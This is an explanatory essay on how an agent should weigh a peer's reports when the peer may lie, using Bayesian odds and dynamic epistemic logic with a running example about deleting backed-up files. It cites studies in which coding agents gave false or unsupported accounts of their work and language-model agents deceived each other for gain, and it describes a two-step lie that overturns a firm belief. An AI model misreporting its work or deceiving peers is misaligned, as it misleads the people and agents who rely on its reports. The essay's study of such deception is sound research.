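# How agents should update on peers' reports when some peers may deceive

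## When is another agent's report evidence?

An agent that works with others learns much of what it knows from their reports rather than from its own observations. Philosophers call this source of knowledge testimony and have argued about it for centuries with human speakers in mind, while logicians and statisticians have built formal models of it. Researchers now also study it in groups of language-model agents that divide up a task and message one another about their progress. A peer is another agent in the same system, and an honest agent is one that reports only what it believes and wants its own beliefs to be true. The problem is how an honest agent should update its beliefs when it hears from a peer that may be lying.

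Suppose an honest agent must decide whether to delete the original copies of some files. It cannot see the backup server, but a peer with access to the server reports that the backup is complete. Call this claim p. Deleting the originals frees some disk space and harms nobody if p is true, but the files are lost if p is false.

Coding agents often make false or unsupported claims about their work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 work reports, which are agents' full accounts of what they did, from real sessions with developers. They found that 162 of the reports (37.24%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the agent's own records supported. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and wrote "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong branch. The rate for single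 claims is lower than 37%, since a report usually contains several. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of problems users have when delegating work to agents, 679 cases involve an agent that misrepresented its own actions. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files untouched after reporting otherwise. The rate also depends heavily on the set-up. In one configuration that *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) tested, premature claims of completion ended only 1.6% of runs.

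### Reports and instructions

A report, such as "The backup is complete," states that something is the case. An agent that receives one has to ask whether it is true, whereas for an instruction, such as "Delete the originals," the agent has to ask whether the sender has the authority to give it.

AI developers have done a good deal of work on authority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command", a framework for deciding which instructions apply in a given situation. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, a commentary on Anthropic's document about how its Claude models should behave, covers both authority and evidence. It advises models to follow instructions only from their principals (the parties they act for) and to trust information only if they trust its source.

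A peer's authority to give instructions doesn't determine whether its reports are true. A peer with no right to order a deletion may be the only one that can see the backup server, and the person in charge may be wrong about whether the backup ran. A report can also have the same effect as an instruction. If an agent has a standing order to delete originals once their backup is complete, any peer that can convince it the backup is complete can make it delete the files without issuing a command. Rules about who may give instructions don't prevent this, because the only instruction involved is the standing order, which is legitimate.

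### Lies, bluffs and mistakes

Suppose a peer says that a backup is complete, and it isn't. The kind of failure depends on what the peer believed. If it believed the backup was complete, it made a mistake. If it believed the backup was incomplete, it lied. If it never looked and had no belief either way, it bluffed. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (van Ditmarsch, 2011) sorts announcements in this way, by a formal condition on the speaker's beliefs. The three cases cover every possibility, because a speaker either believes a claim, believes its opposite, or is uncertain.

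Whether the speaker lied does not depend on whether p is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) illustrates this with a story by Sartre, in which a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he believes the man is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be in the cemetery, and the guards arrest him there. The prisoner lied even though his statement was true. A peer could likewise lie by reporting that the backup had succeeded, if it believed that the job had failed and did not know that an automatic retry had since succeeded.

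Under the traditional philosophical definition, a speaker lies by stating something they believe to be false, intending the listener to believe it, and taking the listener for a person. The last condition would make it impossible to lie to a robot. For messages between software agents, it is simpler to define a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, as van Ditmarsch does when he sets intention aside. An instruction cannot be a lie under either definition, because a command doesn't state anything.

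This narrow definition leaves out some deception. A peer might know that the backup job copied an empty folder and still report, "The backup job finished without errors." The report is true, and the peer believes it. Philosophers call this paltering, and most would not count it as lying. But if the agent draws the obvious conclusion that the files are backed up and deletes the originals, it loses them just as it would after a lie.

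A listener can hear the same words whether the speaker is mistaken, lying or bluffing. Van Ditmarsch points out that a lie looks like a truthful announcement to a credulous listener (one that accepts everything), while a listener who already believed the opposite has to work out which of the three it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* cites evidence from social psychology that people are poor at telling when a particular piece of testimony is false, though other researchers dispute it.

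Even full access to the speaker's records may not show whether it was lying. Yang and colleagues could tell whether each claim was supported by comparing it with the commands the agent had run, but they could not tell what the agent believed, or whether a coding agent in the middle of a task has beliefs at all. Their 37% therefore combines mistakes, bluffs and any lies in unknown proportions, and should not be read as a rate of lying.

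### Two ways to describe a belief

Logicians describe what an agent believes by listing the situations it considers possible. The agent believes p if p holds in every situation on its list. In the backup case, the list has two situations before the report, one in which the backup is complete (p) and one in which it is incomplete, so the agent believes neither p nor its opposite. If the agent accepts the report, it removes the situation in which the backup is incomplete and then believes p.

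Van Ditmarsch uses a riddle in which Anne and Bill are each secretly given a number and told only that the two numbers are one apart. Anne gets 2, so she thinks Bill could have 1 or 3. She can also work out that if he has 3, he must be wondering whether she has 2 or 4. The method is good at tracking beliefs about what others believe, and a liar needs such beliefs to judge whether a lie will work.

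The list doesn't show how likely the agent thinks each situation is. An agent that thinks the backup has probably finished and an agent that thinks it has probably failed have the same two situations on their lists. Their credences distinguish them. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a number from 0 to 1. The first agent might have a credence of 0.8 in p and the second 0.2.

### How far an honest report moves a credence

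The arithmetic is shortest with odds. The odds of p are the credence in p divided by the credence in not-p, so a credence of 0.5 corresponds to odds of 1 (even odds), and a credence of 0.8 to odds of 4. To convert back, divide the odds by the odds plus one. Bayes' rule, in the form that Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Bayesian Updating*, teach to students at MIT, is then a single multiplication:

new odds = likelihood ratio × old odds

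The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if its content is true than if it is false:

likelihood ratio = P(peer reports p, if p is true) / P(peer reports p, if p is false)

Suppose the agent starts with even odds that the backup is complete, and the peer is honest and right 95% of the time, whether or not it is complete. The peer reports "complete" with probability 0.95 if the backup is complete, and by mistake with probability 0.05 if it is incomplete. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.05 = 19. After a report of "complete", the agent's odds are 19 × 1 = 19, and its credence is 19/20 = 0.95.

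The credence matches the peer's accuracy here only because the agent started at even odds. If backups on this server nearly always fail, and the agent therefore starts with a credence of 0.05 (odds of 1 to 19), the same report raises it only to 0.5. A starting credence of 0.9 rises to about 0.994. Orloff and Bloom give a medical example in which the starting odds matter a great deal. A disease affects 0.5% of people, and a test for it detects 99% of cases and gives a false alarm in 2% of healthy people. A positive result is strong evidence, multiplying the odds of illness by about 50, but the patient still has only about a 20% chance of being ill.

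A report of p is evidence for p when its likelihood ratio is above 1, and evidence against p when the ratio is below 1. At exactly 1, the report isn't evidence either way. For example, if a script prints "backup complete" at the end of every run, whether or not it copied anything, its message has a ratio of 1, no matter how often the backup succeeds.

Whether evidence supports a claim depends on how probable the evidence would be if the claim were false, as well as on how well it fits the claim. Orloff and Bloom borrow an example about a crime scene where two people left bloodstains, one of a common type that 60% of people have and one of a rare type that 1% have. A suspect has the common type. If he was there, the other person must have had the rare type, which has probability 0.01. If he was not, two random strangers would leave this pair of stains with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.012.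 The ratio is 0.83, so the evidence slightly favors his *not* having been there, even though his blood matches one of the stains. For the backup, the same reasoning requires estimating how likely the peer would have been to say "complete" if the backup had failed.

The calculation above took that probability, 0.05, directly from the peer's error rate, which assumes that the peer says what it believes. In *Exposition of the Theory of Chances and Probabilities* (2019), a nineteenth-century treatise in English translation, Cournot describes a witness who meets this assumption. The witness is conscientious, so their testimony can be wrong only through an error of judgement. One can estimate such a witness's reliability by counting how often their past testimony proved true, but Cournot warns that the figure will differ from one category of case to another.

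The assumption fails if the peer may lie. It may have looked at the server, seen that the backup failed, and said "complete" anyway. The probability of hearing "complete" after a failed backup then depends on the speaker's goals, and can be as high as 1 however accurate the speaker's observations are. *A defense of Columbo* (2010) separates a fact from the report of it when introducing probabilistic reasoning for forensics. In its running example, balls are drawn from one of two boxes, and seeing a white ball makes one box 13 times more credible relative to the other, which turns even odds into a credence of about 93%. The accompanying diagram shows the *reported* colour as a separate item, an effect of the colour drawn. For someone who only hears "white", how much this extra link weakens the evidence depends on how likely the peer is to lie, and in which direction.

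### The two errors

The agent can err by believing a false report or by dismissing a true one. On 1,000 occasions like the one in the calculation, with an honest peer and backups that are complete half the time, the agent hears "complete" 500 times. Of those reports, 475 are true and 25 are false, so an agent that accepts them all makes 25 errors, while one that dismisses them all makes 475.

Dismissing reports is not always the cautious choice. It may be in the backup example, where doing nothing happens to be safe and losing 25 sets of files could easily be worse than leaving 475 disks full for longer than necessary. But suppose the agent already believes that the backup is fine and is about to delete the originals when a peer reports that the backup is corrupt. If the report is true and the agent dismisses it, the files are lost.

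*CONSCIENTIA* (2026), a study of deception and trust among language-model agents in a simulated New York, measures both errors. It defines gullibility as the share of deceivers' suggestions about where to go that the other agents follow, and over-refusal as the share of helpful suggestions from their own side that those agents don't follow. Both scores measure movement, and belief only indirectly, but they show the trade-off. An agent that ignores everyone gets the best possible gullibility score, 0, but the worst possible over-refusal score, 1.

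Philosophers disagree about whether gullibility or excessive doubt should worry us more. Fricker's *Against Gullibility* sets out the thesis that a hearer may assume, without evidence, that a speaker is trustworthy unless there are special circumstances. Critics object that this would license belief in whatever an anonymous blogger writes. They want the hearer to have reasons to think the speaker reliable that don't themselves rest on testimony. Defenders of the thesis reply that hardly anyone could meet this standard. To check Alice's word, one may have to rely on Bill's, and to check Bill's, on Carly's. A traveller who asks a stranger the way to her hotel also seems perfectly justified in following his directions.

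Neither camp recommends distrusting everyone. Philosophers usually place Hume among those who demand reasons for believing a report. But Gelfert (2018) points out in *Testimony* that Hume thought no kind of reasoning was more common or more useful than reasoning from what others tell us, and that people could not live without it.

"Always distrust" is ambiguous. It could mean believing the opposite of whatever a peer says, but then a liar can deceive the agent by telling the truth. In an old joke, a traveller truthfully tells his companion that he is going to Pinsk, and the companion accuses him of lying because he said Pinsk to make him think Minsk.

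An agent that ignores all reports, treating each as if its likelihood ratio were 1, is safe from manipulation but cannot learn things that only its peers know. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which one agent received the true values of a set of cells and reported values to a second agent, which had to choose a cell based only on those reports. The first agent then chose from the remaining cells, so it could gain by misreporting, and 72 of its 128 reports (56.25%) were false. Most of the false reports were small shifts, a 2 reported as a 1 or a 1 as a 2. If the second agent had ignored every report, it would have avoided the 72 false ones but lost the 56 true ones, leaving it with no information about which cell to choose.

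## What does a false public announcement do to agents who believe it?

Suppose the backup has failed, but the peer publicly announces that it is complete, so that all the agents hear the announcement and know that the others hear it too. An agent that accepts the announcement now has a false belief about the server. It probably also has false beliefs about the peer, which it takes to be sincere, and about what the two of them agree on. We can work out all of these beliefs at once using dynamic epistemic logic, the branch of logic that studies how new information changes beliefs. It treats an announcement as an operation on a model of what every agent believes.

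### States and arrows

An epistemic model consists of a set of states, a valuation, and an accessibility relation for each agent. The states are the situations that might be the actual one. The valuation specifies which basic facts are true in each state. An accessibility relation is a set of arrows between states. An arrow from state s to state t means that the agent would consider t possible if s were the actual state. In any given state, an agent believes whatever is true in every state it considers possible.

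The backup example has two states, complete (p is true) and incomplete (p is false). The agent can't see the server, so it has arrows from each state to both. The peer can see the server, so its only arrow from each state leads back to that state. In either state, the peer believes the truth about the backup, and the agent believes neither p nor its opposite. But the agent does believe that the peer knows the answer, because the peer is right in both states the agent considers possible.

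In this model, every agent has an arrow from each state to itself. Nobody ever rules out the actual state, so nobody can have a false belief. A successful lie gives an agent a false belief, so it has to remove that agent's arrow from the actual state to itself.

### Announcements that have to be true

Plaza introduced the standard logic of public announcements in 1989. In this logic, announcing a claim φ deletes every state in which φ is false, along with all arrows to and from it. The claim can be about anything, including someone's beliefs. If the backup is complete and someone announces p, the announcement deletes the state in which the backup is incomplete, and the agent believes p.

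If the backup is incomplete, however, announcing p deletes the actual state. Van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues show in *On the Logic of Lying* that treating a lie as an ordinary update produces a model with no actual world, so there is no state in which to evaluate what the agent believes. To avoid this problem, the logic adopts the convention that any statement of the form "after the truthful announcement of φ, ψ holds" is true when φ is false, whatever ψ is. If the backup is incomplete, it is therefore true both that the files are safe after a truthful announcement of p and that they are lost after one.

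A different convention wouldn't solve the problem. Van Ditmarsch points out that if everybody's beliefs are correct, deleting states keeps them correct, because each surviving state keeps its arrow to itself. A successful lie gives the listener a false belief, which means the listener has no arrow from the actual state to itself. Deleting states can never produce that result from a model in which all beliefs are true.

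### Announcements that only have to be believed

In 1997 Gerbrandy and Groeneveld proposed a different operation, now called believed announcement. It keeps every state and removes only the arrows that lead to states where φ is false.

We can return to the incomplete backup and assume for now that the speaker is outside the model. Before p is announced, the agent has two arrows from the actual state, one leading back to it and one leading to the complete state. The announcement removes the arrow back to the actual state because p is false there. The agent now considers only the complete state possible, so it believes p, although the actual state remains in the model and p is still false there.

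If the backup is in fact complete, announcing p cuts the same arrows, those that lead to the incomplete state. This time the agent's remaining arrow leads from the actual state back to itself, and its new belief is true. The incomplete state remains, but no arrow leads to it, so it doesn't affect what the agent believes. In this case the result is equivalent to Plaza's. Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang (2018) note in *True Lies* that whenever φ is true, deleting states and cutting arrows give results that no formula of the logic distinguishes.

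The two operations differ over whether an announcement has to be true, but both assume that listeners trust it completely, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Technical details of Public Announcement Logic* points out. This is a strong assumption, but Van Ditmarsch starts with believed lies because lying is the exception, so speakers are typically believed, and because detecting lies takes effort. Complete trust still causes a problem when an announcement contradicts what the listener already believes. Cutting arrows then leaves the listener with none, a result that sceptical and revising agents are designed to avoid.

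### The axiom for lies

One axiom captures what a lie does to a listener who believes it. Write Bψ for "the agent believes ψ", [!φ] for "after the truthful announcement of φ", and [¡φ], with the exclamation mark upside down, for "after the lie that φ". Then:

[¡φ]Bψ ↔ (¬φ → B[!φ]ψ)

In words, after the lie that φ, the agent believes ψ if and only if, given that φ is false, the agent believes that ψ holds after a truthful announcement of φ. The speaker is still outside the model and has no beliefs of its own, so a lie is a false announcement, which is why the formula includes the condition that φ is false.

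What a lie makes the agent believe depends on B[!φ]ψ, which describes a belief the agent has *before* anyone speaks. Let φ be "the backup is complete" and ψ be "deleting the originals would lose nothing". Suppose the agent already believes that, after a truthful announcement that the backup was complete, deleting the originals would lose nothing. Then the lie about the backup also makes it believe that deletion is safe, though nobody mentioned deletion. If the agent had instead thought that even a complete backup on this server might be unreadable, the same lie would have convinced it that the backup was complete but not that deletion was safe.

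An agent who believes a lie therefore draws every conclusion it would have drawn from the same announcement made truthfully. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues combine this axiom with similar ones for "not", "and" and basic facts to rewrite any statement about what agents believe after a lie as a statement about what they believed before it. In principle, one can then calculate a lie's effects on beliefs before anyone tells it, but the calculation may be unwieldy. For truthful announcements, removing the announcements from a formula can make it exponentially longer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

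### Putting the speaker in the model

An outside speaker has no uncertainty and no false beliefs. Van Ditmarsch compares the source of true announcements to a benevolent god and the source of false ones to the devil, who can lie but cannot bluff, because bluffing requires uncertainty. A peer can be uncertain or wrong, and its lie should not change its own beliefs.

Treating the peer's announcement of p as an outsider's announcement that *the peer believes p* works only when the peer is truthful. The update cuts everyone's arrows to states where the peer doesn't believe p, including the peer's own. If the backup is incomplete and the peer announces that it is complete, the peer's only arrow leads back to the actual state, where it believes that the backup is incomplete. The announcement cuts that arrow, which makes the peer's beliefs inconsistent.

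Van Ditmarsch's agent announcement logic avoids this by giving the speaker and the addressee different rules. The speaker keeps all its arrows, while the addressee keeps only those that lead to states where the speaker believes φ. These rules apply to every kind of announcement, and only the preconditions differ: a truthful speaker believes φ, a lying speaker believes φ is false, and a bluffing speaker believes neither.

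After lying about the backup, the peer still believes that it is incomplete. The agent believes that the backup is complete and that the peer believes this too. The agent also believes that this is a common belief between them, which means that both believe it, both believe that both believe it, and so on.

"Truthful" here means sincere, so a peer that is honestly mistaken also makes a truthful announcement. Suppose we add a state, which the agent also considers possible, where the backup is incomplete but the peer has misread the log and believes that it is complete. When the peer announces p, the agent keeps its arrow to the new state, because the peer believes p there. The agent comes to believe that the peer believes p, but not that p is true. The rule makes the addressee trust the speaker's sincerity, but any trust in the speaker's accuracy has to come from what the addressee already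 believes about the speaker.

### Three actions that sound the same

An action model can express the same logic and makes the agent's trust easier to see. It is built like an epistemic model, but with actions in place of states, and each action has a precondition. For an announcement by the peer, the actions are telling the truth, lying and bluffing. The peer knows which of these it is doing, so its only arrow from each action leads back to that action. The agent's arrows all lead to truth-telling, because the agent thinks the peer is telling the truth whatever the peer is doing.

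The model after an announcement contains a pair for each state and each action whose precondition holds in that state. An agent has an arrow from one pair to another if it has an arrow from the first state to the second and from the first action to the second.

In the two-state backup example, the complete state pairs with truth-telling and the incomplete state pairs with lying. Bluffing pairs with neither state, because the peer always knows whether the backup is complete. If the actual pair is "incomplete, lying", the agent has an arrow from it to "complete, truth-telling", because it had an arrow from the incomplete state to the complete state and has one from lying to truth-telling. It has no arrow from "incomplete, lying" to itself, because it has none from lying to lying. The agent therefore believes that the backup is complete and that the peer is telling the truth.

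Changing the agent's arrows between actions models a different kind of listener. For example, an agent that always considers a lie possible has arrows from every action to all three actions. After the peer says "complete", this agent still has arrows to both pairs, so it is as uncertain about the backup as it was before.

Van Ditmarsch and colleagues get the same result for a simplified version of the game Liar's Dice. One player tosses a coin, looks at it in secret, and announces heads or tails, truthfully or not. The other player then decides whether to challenge a claim of heads. In their logical analysis, hearing "heads" doesn't change the second player's beliefs about the coin. They explain that ordinary lies differ because people in public discourse usually assume that others speak only the truth, whereas everyone in the game knows that the others will say whatever improves their payoff.

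They also acknowledge that this analysis is too crude. The player who tosses the coin does best by always announcing heads after heads and lying a third of the time after tails. A listener who hears "heads" should therefore be 75% confident that the coin landed heads, and arrows cannot represent that degree of confidence.

### What Anne and Bill learn from a lie

In the consecutive-numbers riddle, Anne and Bill have secret numbers that are one apart, and they make reports about their own knowledge. The lowest possible number is 0. Anne has 2, as before, and Bill has 3, so the actual state is (2,3), with Anne's number first. Anne considers (2,1) and (2,3) possible, while Bill considers (2,3) and (4,3) possible.

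Suppose both tell the truth. Anne says that she doesn't know Bill's number. This rules out (0,1), because if she had 0, she would have known that he had 1. Bill then says that he doesn't know Anne's number. This rules out (2,1), because if he had 1, he would have known from Anne's remark that she had 2 rather than 0. Anne can now work out that Bill has 3, and she says that she knows his number. If she had 4, she would not know whether he had 3 or 5, so Bill concludes that she has 2.

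Suppose Anne begins by falsely saying that she knows Bill's number. She could know it at this point only if she had 0. Bill has 3, so he knows that she has 2 or 4, and he catches the lie. If he had held 1, he would have believed her and concluded that she had 0. Anne thought he might have either number, so she couldn't tell in advance whether the lie would work, because that depended only on Bill's own information.

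Bill's lie has a different effect. Anne truthfully says that she doesn't know his number, and Bill then falsely says that he knows hers. Anne thinks that he has 1 or 3. He could know her number by now if he had 1, but not if he had 3, so she concludes that he has 1. She then announces, sincerely but wrongly, that she knows his number.

Bill learns Anne's number from her mistake. He thinks that she has 2 or 4. If she had 4, she would have expected him to have 3 or 5. Neither number would have let him know hers, so she would have caught his lie. Since she believed him, she must have 2. His claim to know her number was a lie when he made it, but it is now true.

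Bill learns Anne's number from her second announcement, just as he would have if he had told the truth. The difference is that his lie makes Anne believe he has 1. Although she has been honest throughout, her last announcement is false, and it reveals her own number to Bill.

Bill can tell that Anne is mistaken and not lying because both of them know exactly how the numbers were chosen and what each could have known at the start. Van Ditmarsch argues that without this common knowledge, Bill might be wrong about the facts or about Anne's beliefs, and could not tell a mistake from a lie.

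### Reports that change their own truth

Bill's lie became true only after Anne replied. Some claims change from true to false, or from false to true, as soon as the listener accepts them.

Suppose the backup is complete, the agent is unsure about it, and the peer says, "The backup is complete, and you don't believe that it is." The statement is true, but once the agent accepts it, the agent believes that the backup is complete, so the second half becomes false. Logicians call this a Moore sentence, after the philosopher G. E. Moore, who discussed how odd it is to say that you went to the pictures last Tuesday but don't believe that you did. Accepting a report is therefore different from adding its words to a list of beliefs. An agent that stored the peer's sentence as a lasting fact would be storing a falsehood, even though the peer was honest and correct.

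The opposite can happen too. Suppose the backup is incomplete, the agent is unsure whether it is complete, and the peer says, "The backup is complete, or you believe that it is." Both halves are false, so the statement is too. The agent knows that it doesn't currently believe the backup is complete, so it reasons that the statement can be true only if the first half is. It therefore cuts its arrow to the incomplete state and comes to believe that the backup is complete. That belief makes the second half, and so the whole statement, true, even though the backup is still incomplete.

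Ågotnes and colleagues call a claim like this a true lie. They classify claims by what always happens to their truth when someone announces them and the listeners believe it:

| Kind of claim | Before the announcement | After the announcement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | True | True | "The backup is complete." |
| Self-refuting | True | False | "The backup is complete, and you don't believe that it is." |
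| True lie | False | True | "The backup is complete, or you believe that it is." |
| Impossible lie | False | False | "The backup is complete." |

The plain report about the backup appears twice, once as a claim that stays true and once as a claim that stays false, because announcing it doesn't affect the server. An announcement alone can change whether a claim is true only if the claim is at least partly about beliefs.

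A false statement that becomes true when announced may become false again if the announcement is repeated. Yamada (2026), in *Classification of σ-validity in iterated announcements*, disproves a conjecture by Ågotnes and colleagues about repeated announcements. A successful claim that starts out true remains true however often it is repeated. But for any number k, Yamada constructs a true lie that can start out false, become true and stay true for k announcements, and then become false at the next one. By contrast, the statement "The backup is complete, or you believe that it is" stays true under any number of repetitions.

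Facts can also change because people act on what they hear. Ågotnes and colleagues adapt a Chinese folktale in which Yingtai and Shanbo each want to go to a party only if the other is going, and neither plans to go. Their friend Mei privately tells each of them that the other is coming. Both statements are false when Mei makes them, but they become true because Yingtai and Shanbo each change their plans. Modeling this requires private announcements and a second kind of action that changes facts as well as beliefs.

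It matters that the lie itself brings about the change. In another story they discuss, an army carves "Pang Juan dies under this tree" on a tree at the site of an ambush. The enemy general Pang Juan lights a torch to read it, which gives away his position, and he dies there. The carving comes true, but he would have died whatever it said. Yingtai and Shanbo, however, go to the party because they believe what Mei told them.

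Agents that coordinate with one another could face the same situation as Yingtai and Shanbo. A peer might falsely tell each of two agents that the other has already agreed to a plan, and so lead both to agree. If either agent checked afterwards, it would find that the other had agreed, and it might trust the peer more as a result.

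## What should an agent do with an announcement that contradicts its beliefs?

Suppose the agent has read a failure notice and believes the backup is incomplete, so all its arrows lead to states where the backup is incomplete. A peer then announces that the backup is complete. A credulous agent, which accepts every announcement, cuts all these arrows and has none left.

The agent believes every claim because no state is left in which a claim could be false. It believes that the backup is complete and that it is incomplete, that deleting the originals is safe and that deleting them would lose the files. The logic itself stays consistent, as Van Ditmarsch points out, but the agent's beliefs contradict each other and no longer give it a reason to choose one action over another.

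An announcement can contradict an agent's beliefs even when nobody lies. For example, an agent may wrongly believe that a backup is complete when an honest peer tells it that the job failed. The agent therefore needs a rule for contradictions that it can apply without knowing who is right. It can either reject the announcement or accept it and give up an earlier belief.

### Keeping the earlier belief

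A sceptical agent rejects an announcement if it already believes the opposite, and otherwise accepts it. Steiner proposed this rule in 2006. Van Ditmarsch retells Steiner's comparison of such an agent to someone who hears unwelcome news by phone, shouts that the connection is bad and hangs up before the caller can repeat it. The name "sceptical" can mislead, because a sceptical agent is as trusting as a credulous one on any question where it has no opinion.

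With one listener and a speaker outside the model, the rule needs an action model with three actions:

- a true announcement that the listener can believe
- a false announcement that the listener can believe
- an announcement, true or false, whose opposite the listener already believes

If the listener can believe an announcement, the arrow from that announcement leads to the true announcement, as it does for a credulous listener. An unbelievable announcement has an arrow only to itself, so a listener that hears one keeps all its arrows between states and all its beliefs.

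Two listeners, Anne and Bill, need seven actions. The announcement can be true or false, and each listener may or may not already believe the opposite, which makes eight combinations. If both believe the opposite and so reject the announcement, its truth makes no difference to them, and one action covers both cases. If only Anne rejects it, the true and false cases need separate actions, because Bill mistakes the false announcement for the true one. By the same count, ten listeners would need 2,047 actions.

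A listener that rejects an announcement can still learn from it. Suppose Anne believes the backup is incomplete and thinks Bill may have no opinion. After a public announcement that the backup is complete, she still believes it is incomplete, but she now thinks Bill may believe it is complete.

The agent may also learn something about the speaker. In the consecutive-numbers riddle, Bill has 3 and catches Anne's lie that she knows his number. If he is sceptical, he still thinks she could have 2 or 4. With 4, she would have known that he had 3 or 5 and would catch the lie either way. With 2, she could hope that he had 1 and would believe her. Van Ditmarsch remarks that this gives Bill an informal reason to think she has 2. The reason depends on assuming that Anne wanted him to believe her, which the logic doesn't represent.

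### The first report wins

Under the sceptical rule, the agent keeps believing whichever report it heard first. Suppose a backup has failed and the agent has no opinion about it. One peer falsely says that the backup is complete, and the agent accepts this. Another peer then truthfully says that it failed, but the agent rejects this report because it contradicts what it now believes. If the same two reports had arrived in the opposite order, the agent would have believed the truth and rejected the lie.

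Li and van Eijck (2022), in *Public Announcements, Public Lies and Recoveries*, prove that once a sceptical agent has accepted any claim about plain facts, announcing its negation cannot undo the belief. This also applies to groups. If all the sceptical agents in an audience are undecided, they will all believe a single public lie and continue to believe it after a public correction.

A sceptical agent with true beliefs is safe from a plain lie, but Li and van Eijck describe a two-step lie that can overturn even a firm conviction. The liar first suggests that the claim may be true and then asserts it.

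One model separates an agent's convictions from its background knowledge, which no announcement can change. In this model, an agent convinced that p is false can come to accept p in two steps. The first step, read as "there is no evidence that p is false", gives the agent new arrows to all the states where p is true that its convictions rule out but its background knowledge allows. The agent now considers p possible, so it no longer has grounds to reject an announcement of p. In the second step, the speaker announces p, and the agent accepts it and cuts its arrows to the states where p is false.

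An honest peer can use these steps to correct a false belief caused by a lie. If the agent wrongly believes that the backup is complete, the peer first says, "There is no evidence that the backup is complete," and then, "It is incomplete." A liar can use the same steps to replace a true belief with a false one. If the agent correctly believes that the backup is incomplete, the liar first says, "There is no evidence that the backup is incomplete," and then, "It is complete." Either peer will succeed unless the agent's background knowledge rules out the claim.

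Li and van Eijck illustrate the honest use with a tribe whose members can hunt a stag, which succeeds only if everyone joins in, or catch hares separately. A priestess has chosen the stag, but a dishonest elder announces that she has chosen hares. An honest elder cannot simply contradict him, but must first say that there is no evidence that she chose hares, and only then say that she chose the stag.

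It isn't obvious why the agent would accept the opening step. An agent convinced that the backup is incomplete also believes that it doesn't consider a complete backup possible, so by its own rule it should reject the suggestion as well as the lie. Li and van Eijck acknowledge this difficulty. They reply that people may forget a conviction, and that changing one usually takes a trusted speaker, with explanation, persuasion or repetition, all of which their model leaves out. Their result therefore shows what happens if the first step succeeds, but doesn't show how easily it succeeds.

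An agent can recognise some false announcements if it keeps its evidence as well as its conclusions. For example, if a peer announces "There is no evidence that the backup is incomplete", an agent that still has the failure notice can see that this is false, but one that stored only the conclusion "backup incomplete" can't check the announcement against the notice.

### Changing the earlier belief

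A revising agent accepts the announcement and gives up earlier beliefs to stay consistent. A list of possible states doesn't determine what the agent should believe instead, so logicians add a plausibility order, which ranks the states from most to least plausible. The agent believes what is true in the most plausible states and knows what is true in all the states it hasn't ruled out.

An announcement can reorder the states by plausibility without deleting any. There are two standard ways to do this. A radical upgrade with p moves every state where p is true above every state where p is false, and keeps the old order within each group. A conservative upgrade moves only the most plausible states where p is true to the top, and keeps the old order among the rest.

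Van Ditmarsch obtains the effect of a radical upgrade from a general rule by Baltag and Smets, which ranks actions as well as states. The agent ranks state-action pairs by the plausibility of their actions, and uses its earlier ranking of the states only to break ties. An agent that finds truth-telling more plausible than lying will therefore rank "complete, truth-telling" above "incomplete, lying", however strongly it had believed that the backup was incomplete. If it finds truth-telling and lying equally plausible, the announcement leaves its ranking of the states unchanged.

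With only two states, radical and conservative upgrades do the same thing, so the example needs a second fact. Suppose the backup failed because of a disk error. The agent believes, correctly, that the backup is incomplete, but it thinks that the job ran out of time and that there was no disk error. Its ranking, from most to least plausible, is:

1. incomplete, no error
2. incomplete, error
3. complete, no error
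4. complete, error

One peer now lies that the backup is complete. Another peer, who knows nothing about the backup's status, then truthfully reports a disk error.

| Announcement | Ranking after a radical upgrade | Ranking after a conservative upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| "The backup is complete." (lie) | complete, no error; complete, error; incomplete, no error; incomplete, error | complete, no error; incomplete, no error; incomplete, error; complete, error |
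| "There was a disk error." (true) | complete, error; incomplete, error; complete, no error; incomplete, no error | incomplete, error; complete, no error; incomplete, no error; complete, error |

After the lie, both agents believe that the backup is complete and that there was no error. Their beliefs diverge when they hear about the disk error. The radical agent had moved up both states in which the backup is complete, so it still believes the lie. The conservative agent had moved up only the one with no disk error, which the news contradicts. It falls back on its older ranking and again believes that the backup is incomplete, although nobody has denied the lie.

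If a peer directly announces that the backup is incomplete, both agents immediately stop believing the lie. The conservative agent can also stop believing it after hearing news about something else, as in this example, while the radical agent usually needs someone to contradict the lie itself.

The same property is a disadvantage for the conservative agent when the first peer was honest. If the backup had finished despite the disk error, the radical agent would have ended up with the truth and the conservative agent would have dropped a true belief. Which upgrade is better depends on how likely the peer was to lie, which the ranking doesn't include.

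A sceptical agent sides with whoever spoke first and a revising agent with whoever spoke last, but both will believe a lie again if the peer repeats it after the correction. In the film *The Invention of Lying*, which van Ditmarsch uses as an example, the first man ever to lie announces a fact, then its negation, then the fact again, and his listeners believe him each time.

The ranking of actions also affects how the agent explains a false report. When the speaker is a peer inside the model, van Ditmarsch ranks truth-telling as most plausible, then bluffing, then lying, since that is about as charitable as a listener can be. Suppose the agent accepts the report that the backup is complete, then inspects the server and finds that it isn't. The agent will conclude that the peer made an honest mistake if it considers that possible. Otherwise it will conclude that the peer was bluffing or, if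 it rules that out too, that the peer lied. The agent may therefore still believe that a lying peer was sincere, even after finding that the report was false.

### Making trust explicit

The agents described so far trust each announcement because their update rule requires it. *Dynamic Logic of Trust-Based Beliefs* (Jiang, Naumov and Zhang, 2025) instead makes trust a separate input and describes what an agent would believe if it trusted a given set of sources.

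In April 2013, for example, hackers tweeted from the Associated Press account that there had been two explosions in the White House and that President Obama was injured. Within two minutes the S&P 500 share index fell by 0.95%, wiping out $136.5 billion in value. A former employee of a trading firm blamed programs that monitor the news and trade automatically.

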